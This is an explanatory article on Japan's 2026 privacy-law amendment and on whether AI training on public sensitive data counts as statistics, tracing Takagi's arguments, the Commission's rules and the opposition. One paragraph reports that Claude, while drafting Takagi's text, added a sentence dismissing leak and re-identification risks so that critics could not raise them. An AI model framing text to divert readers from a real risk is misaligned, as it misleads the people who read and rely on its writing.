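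In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data or obtain them through queries, using means people might reasonably use. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

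Takagi has given a partial answer. When he asked Claude in January 2026 how his opponents might respond, it raised memorisation and answered with his June 2024 points about dispersed meaning and improper output. It added that a user who prompts a model for personal details is responsible for the result. The February text sets the problem aside with a sentence stating that separate safeguards deal with leaks and re-identification. Claude wrote in the drafting log that it added this sentence to stop critics from changing the subject to such risks. Takagi has no known reply to the extraction experiments or the Board's opinion.

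Memorisation is a more serious problem for the statistical argument than this suggests. Suppose the neighbour from the blog post applies for a job, and the employer asks a chatbot about her health. If the model has memorised the post, it may reveal her diabetes. Takagi told Sogabe that anyone who applies a model to a person must supply data about that person separately, but this employer has supplied only a name. The employer may then reject her because her diagnosis was in the training data, which is the kind of connection the 1997 memorandum rules out. The memorandum's case for leniency also depends on statistical results concerning "mass phenomena", but her diagnosis concerns one person.

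Takagi could still say that the employer is at fault if diabetes has no bearing on the job, and that the developer should have blocked the answer. The AI experts at the Commission's hearings gave his approach some practical support, saying that removing everything about one person from the training data is extremely difficult and that controlling a model's output is more realistic. Output control works best for a company like OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can filter the answers. A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download cannot make users keep the filter on.

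## Does Japan's law reform answer the objection?

Japan's parliament changed the consent rule in July 2026. Once the change takes effect, a developer will be able to copy public web pages that mention people's illnesses without those people's consent, as long as it uses the information only to create statistics, which includes some AI development. Takagi gets much of the result he wanted for AI training, but not for the reason he gave. A developer needs an exemption only if crawling a page counts as acquiring the information on it, and Takagi thinks it should not.

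### From the review to the new law

The Commission began its review of the Act in November 2023, five months after the OpenAI notice. In October 2024 it published a paper of "viewpoints" that reopened some of the Act's basic premises. Fumio Shimpo's *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* records that the hearings of late 2024, in which Takagi took part, were about these viewpoints. The Commission's reform policy of 9 January 2026 describes the review as a return to fundamentals, such as whether a use of data affects the individual's rights and interests.

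By early 2025 the Commission was treating AI training as a kind of statistics. According to the transcript Takagi quotes, the lawyer Kuroda said at a round table on 7 February that a Commission paper put AI training under "and the like" in the phrase "statistical information and the like", and he doubted that the analogy held. The first theme of the Commission's position of 5 March 2025 was how far people should be involved in the handling of their data. By January 2026 the Commission planned to drop the consent requirement for acquiring public sensitive information used only for statistics and the like, and the cabinet approved the bill on 7 April.

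Takagi had argued for this result before the Commission settled on it, but no known document credits him with the change. He was one of eight experts who had given the Commission opinions by April 2025. It had also received opinions from 22 organisations, including the bar federation, consumer groups and Keidanren, the main business federation. His conclusion about training also had majority support at the hearings.

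The lower house passed the bill in May and the upper house on 10 July, with votes from the ruling coalition, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). The government promulgated it on 17 July as Law No. 56 of 2026. By the end of July, the Commission had prepared a paper on its work after the enactment.

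The cabinet will set a start date for the main provisions that falls within two years of promulgation, so by July 2028. Some provisions, including those on penalties, start on 17 January 2027, according to Masayuki Watanabe (2026), in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*. Until the exemption takes effect, developers remain under the same consent rule as in June 2023.

### Which AI development counts as statistics?

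Article 2(13) of the amended Act defines "creation of statistics and the like" (*tōkei sakusei tō*) as extracting and analysing elements of a large amount of information to produce information about the trends or characteristics of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual. The activity must also be one that the Commission's rules list as unlikely to harm individual rights, so AI development does not qualify automatically.

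Watanabe and colleagues, who analysed the bill in May 2026, think pre-training a language model probably counts as statistics under the bill, because the model learns general patterns of language from a vast amount of text. Developers would have to check the later stages one by one. Adding general medical knowledge to a finished model could count as statistics, but tuning it to one customer's tastes and habits probably would not, because the result concerns that customer. Personal information in users' prompts needs a different legal basis.

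In a 1 October 2026 paper on the forthcoming rules, the Commission's secretariat describes the qualifying activity as making statistics or AI models that no longer correspond to specific individuals. The developer must also have systems to prevent other uses, unlawful sharing and reconstruction of the original data, and to delete data it no longer needs.

Under this description, training a model that can repeat the blogger's sentence about the neighbour's diabetes would not seem to qualify, because the model still contains information that corresponds to the neighbour. But the developer copies the text long before anyone can test what the model has memorised, and the Commission has yet to settle whether the developer would lose the exemption if the model later failed such a test.

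Parliament gave mixed instructions on this point. In a resolution attached to the bill, the lower house committee asked the government not to interpret the concept so restrictively that it narrowed the exemption in practice. The upper house committee asked the government for a "proper" interpretation and asked it to consider the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information about them.

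### Copying and sharing without consent

Under the new Article 30-2(1), a business may acquire sensitive information without consent if the information is currently public and the business needs it to create statistics, or to give it to someone else who will. The business must publish its name, a description of what it will create, and any other details the rules require. It no longer matters who made the information public, so the developer can copy the blogger's post about the neighbour, which the present exception does not cover.

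In return, the developer must keep its public notice up to date for as long as it handles the information, and normally announce changes in advance. It must also keep to the purpose it published, whereas the ordinary rules let a business change its purpose to a reasonably related one. It generally may not pass the information on, and the secretariat lists duties to keep the information secure and to supervise staff and contractors.

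These duties avoid the weakness in Takagi's cut-off because they apply as soon as a company relying on the exemption copies the pages. If the company later decides to build a table of names and illnesses, it will need another legal basis.

The exemption for sharing goes further because it covers information that was never public. Article 30-2(5) lets a business give personal information to a recipient that will use it solely to create statistics. Both sides must publish the details and agree in writing that the transfer relies on the exemption. The clinic could then give a developer its patient list without asking the patients.

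According to the secretariat's diagram, even under the exemption a business may not hand over high-risk data that the recipient does not need and that is technically easy to remove. If the training works as well without patients' names, the clinic may have to remove them. The exemption also does not clearly override a doctor's duty of confidentiality, and the upper house committee asked the government to explain how the two fit together.

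A business that breaks these limits may have to pay a surcharge equal to its financial gain, but only in serious cases. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the conditions include a lack of due care, more than 1,000 people involved and a substantial infringement of their rights.

The reform also makes it easier for the Commission to issue orders. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Katsuya Uga, a scholar of administrative law, told BUSINESS LAWYERS that the old conditions were so strict that the Commission had issued only one urgent order in 20 years. After the reform, it can issue an ordinary order when there is a risk of serious harm to people's rights, even if the harm is not yet imminent.

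### What is left of the OpenAI notice?

The Act applies to foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services, as PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains. OpenAI could therefore use the exemption if its training qualifies. That would affect the four measures in the 2023 notice differently:

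1. **Keeping sensitive information out.** This would still be needed to some extent, because the exemption covers only information that the developer needs to handle. Watanabe and colleagues expect developers to filter what they can and rely on the exemption for the rest. The Commission plans to explain "need" in its guidelines.
2. **Reducing it soon after collection.** The developer would hold the information lawfully, so the original reason for haste disappears. It would still have to delete data it no longer needed.
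3. **Deleting or anonymising what it discovers before building the dataset.** This could hardly remain a general duty, since the exemption exists to let developers train on such information. A developer might still do it to stop the model from memorising someone's details.
4. **Honouring requests not to collect from a particular site.** This has the best claim to survive. Watanabe and colleagues argue that it fits a rule limited to what the developer needs, though they cite no article that expressly requires it.

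In their May newsletter, the same lawyers still recommended all four measures. In their later slides, they stressed only the fourth, which is easier to reconcile with the new rule. All four would still matter for sensitive information outside the exemption, such as text from non-public pages or text that the developer also wants to use for targeted advertising.

As far as is known, the Commission has not withdrawn or revised the notice, or published a follow-up. It has no pressing reason to withdraw the notice while the old consent rule applies. In the slides, Watanabe and colleagues say that the notice was meant to stay within existing law but was somewhat extra-legal in practice. That fits the tension between the notice's ban and its four measures.

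### Takagi's comments and the opposition

Takagi predicted objections to the plan before the cabinet approved the bill. On 28 January 2026 he wrote that he no longer heard any opposition, but expected the media and the bar federation to object once the bill reached parliament and to rally behind *The Great Scrape*. In February he predicted a further objection, that training a model is not statistics.

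In the prompts he published with that entry, he also worried that the French regulator's view could affect the EU's adequacy decision for Japan, a finding that Japan protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there from the EU. He is not known to have commented on the bill or the enacted law.

Opposition to the bill centred on medical records. According to Watanabe's July newsletter, the main dispute was whether businesses should be able to acquire and share sensitive information, including medical histories with names and addresses, without consent. The Communist Party opposed the bill, and its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, objected to sharing such histories under people's real names. The magazine *FACTA* reported that the Japan Medical Association had called the change "extremely dangerous". Business groups had also raised objections during the review, but the ones Shimpo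 mentions concerned the surcharge.

*FACTA* also warned of a dystopia in which organisations use data to evaluate people and discriminate against them. Takagi puts the same danger first. The exemption does not allow a recipient to use the data that way. Enforcement is a bigger worry, since patients may never see the public notice. Uga regretted that the reform left out lawsuits by organisations, which might have given people another way to act.

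### How close is the reform to Takagi's position?

The secretariat justifies the exemption partly by arguing that statistics that no longer correspond to specific people pose little risk to individuals. Takagi makes a similar argument for treating training as statistics. The exemption also fits his preference for legally banning other uses rather than relying on individual consent.

On crawling, however, the Commission has moved further from Takagi's position. The secretariat's 2026 diagram lists web scraping as an example of acquiring sensitive information, while the 2023 notice left open whether it counted. A developer that crawls the blogger's post but fails to publish the required notice would again be subject to the consent rule, even if it never looked anyone up.

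The reform also keeps the category of sensitive information, which Takagi considers unnecessary. It creates another special category for biometric data that can be collected without the person noticing, mainly facial features. The changes Watanabe (2026) sets out in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* do not include a general relevance rule. The lender in Takagi's example would still have no express duty to justify using customers' taste in music.
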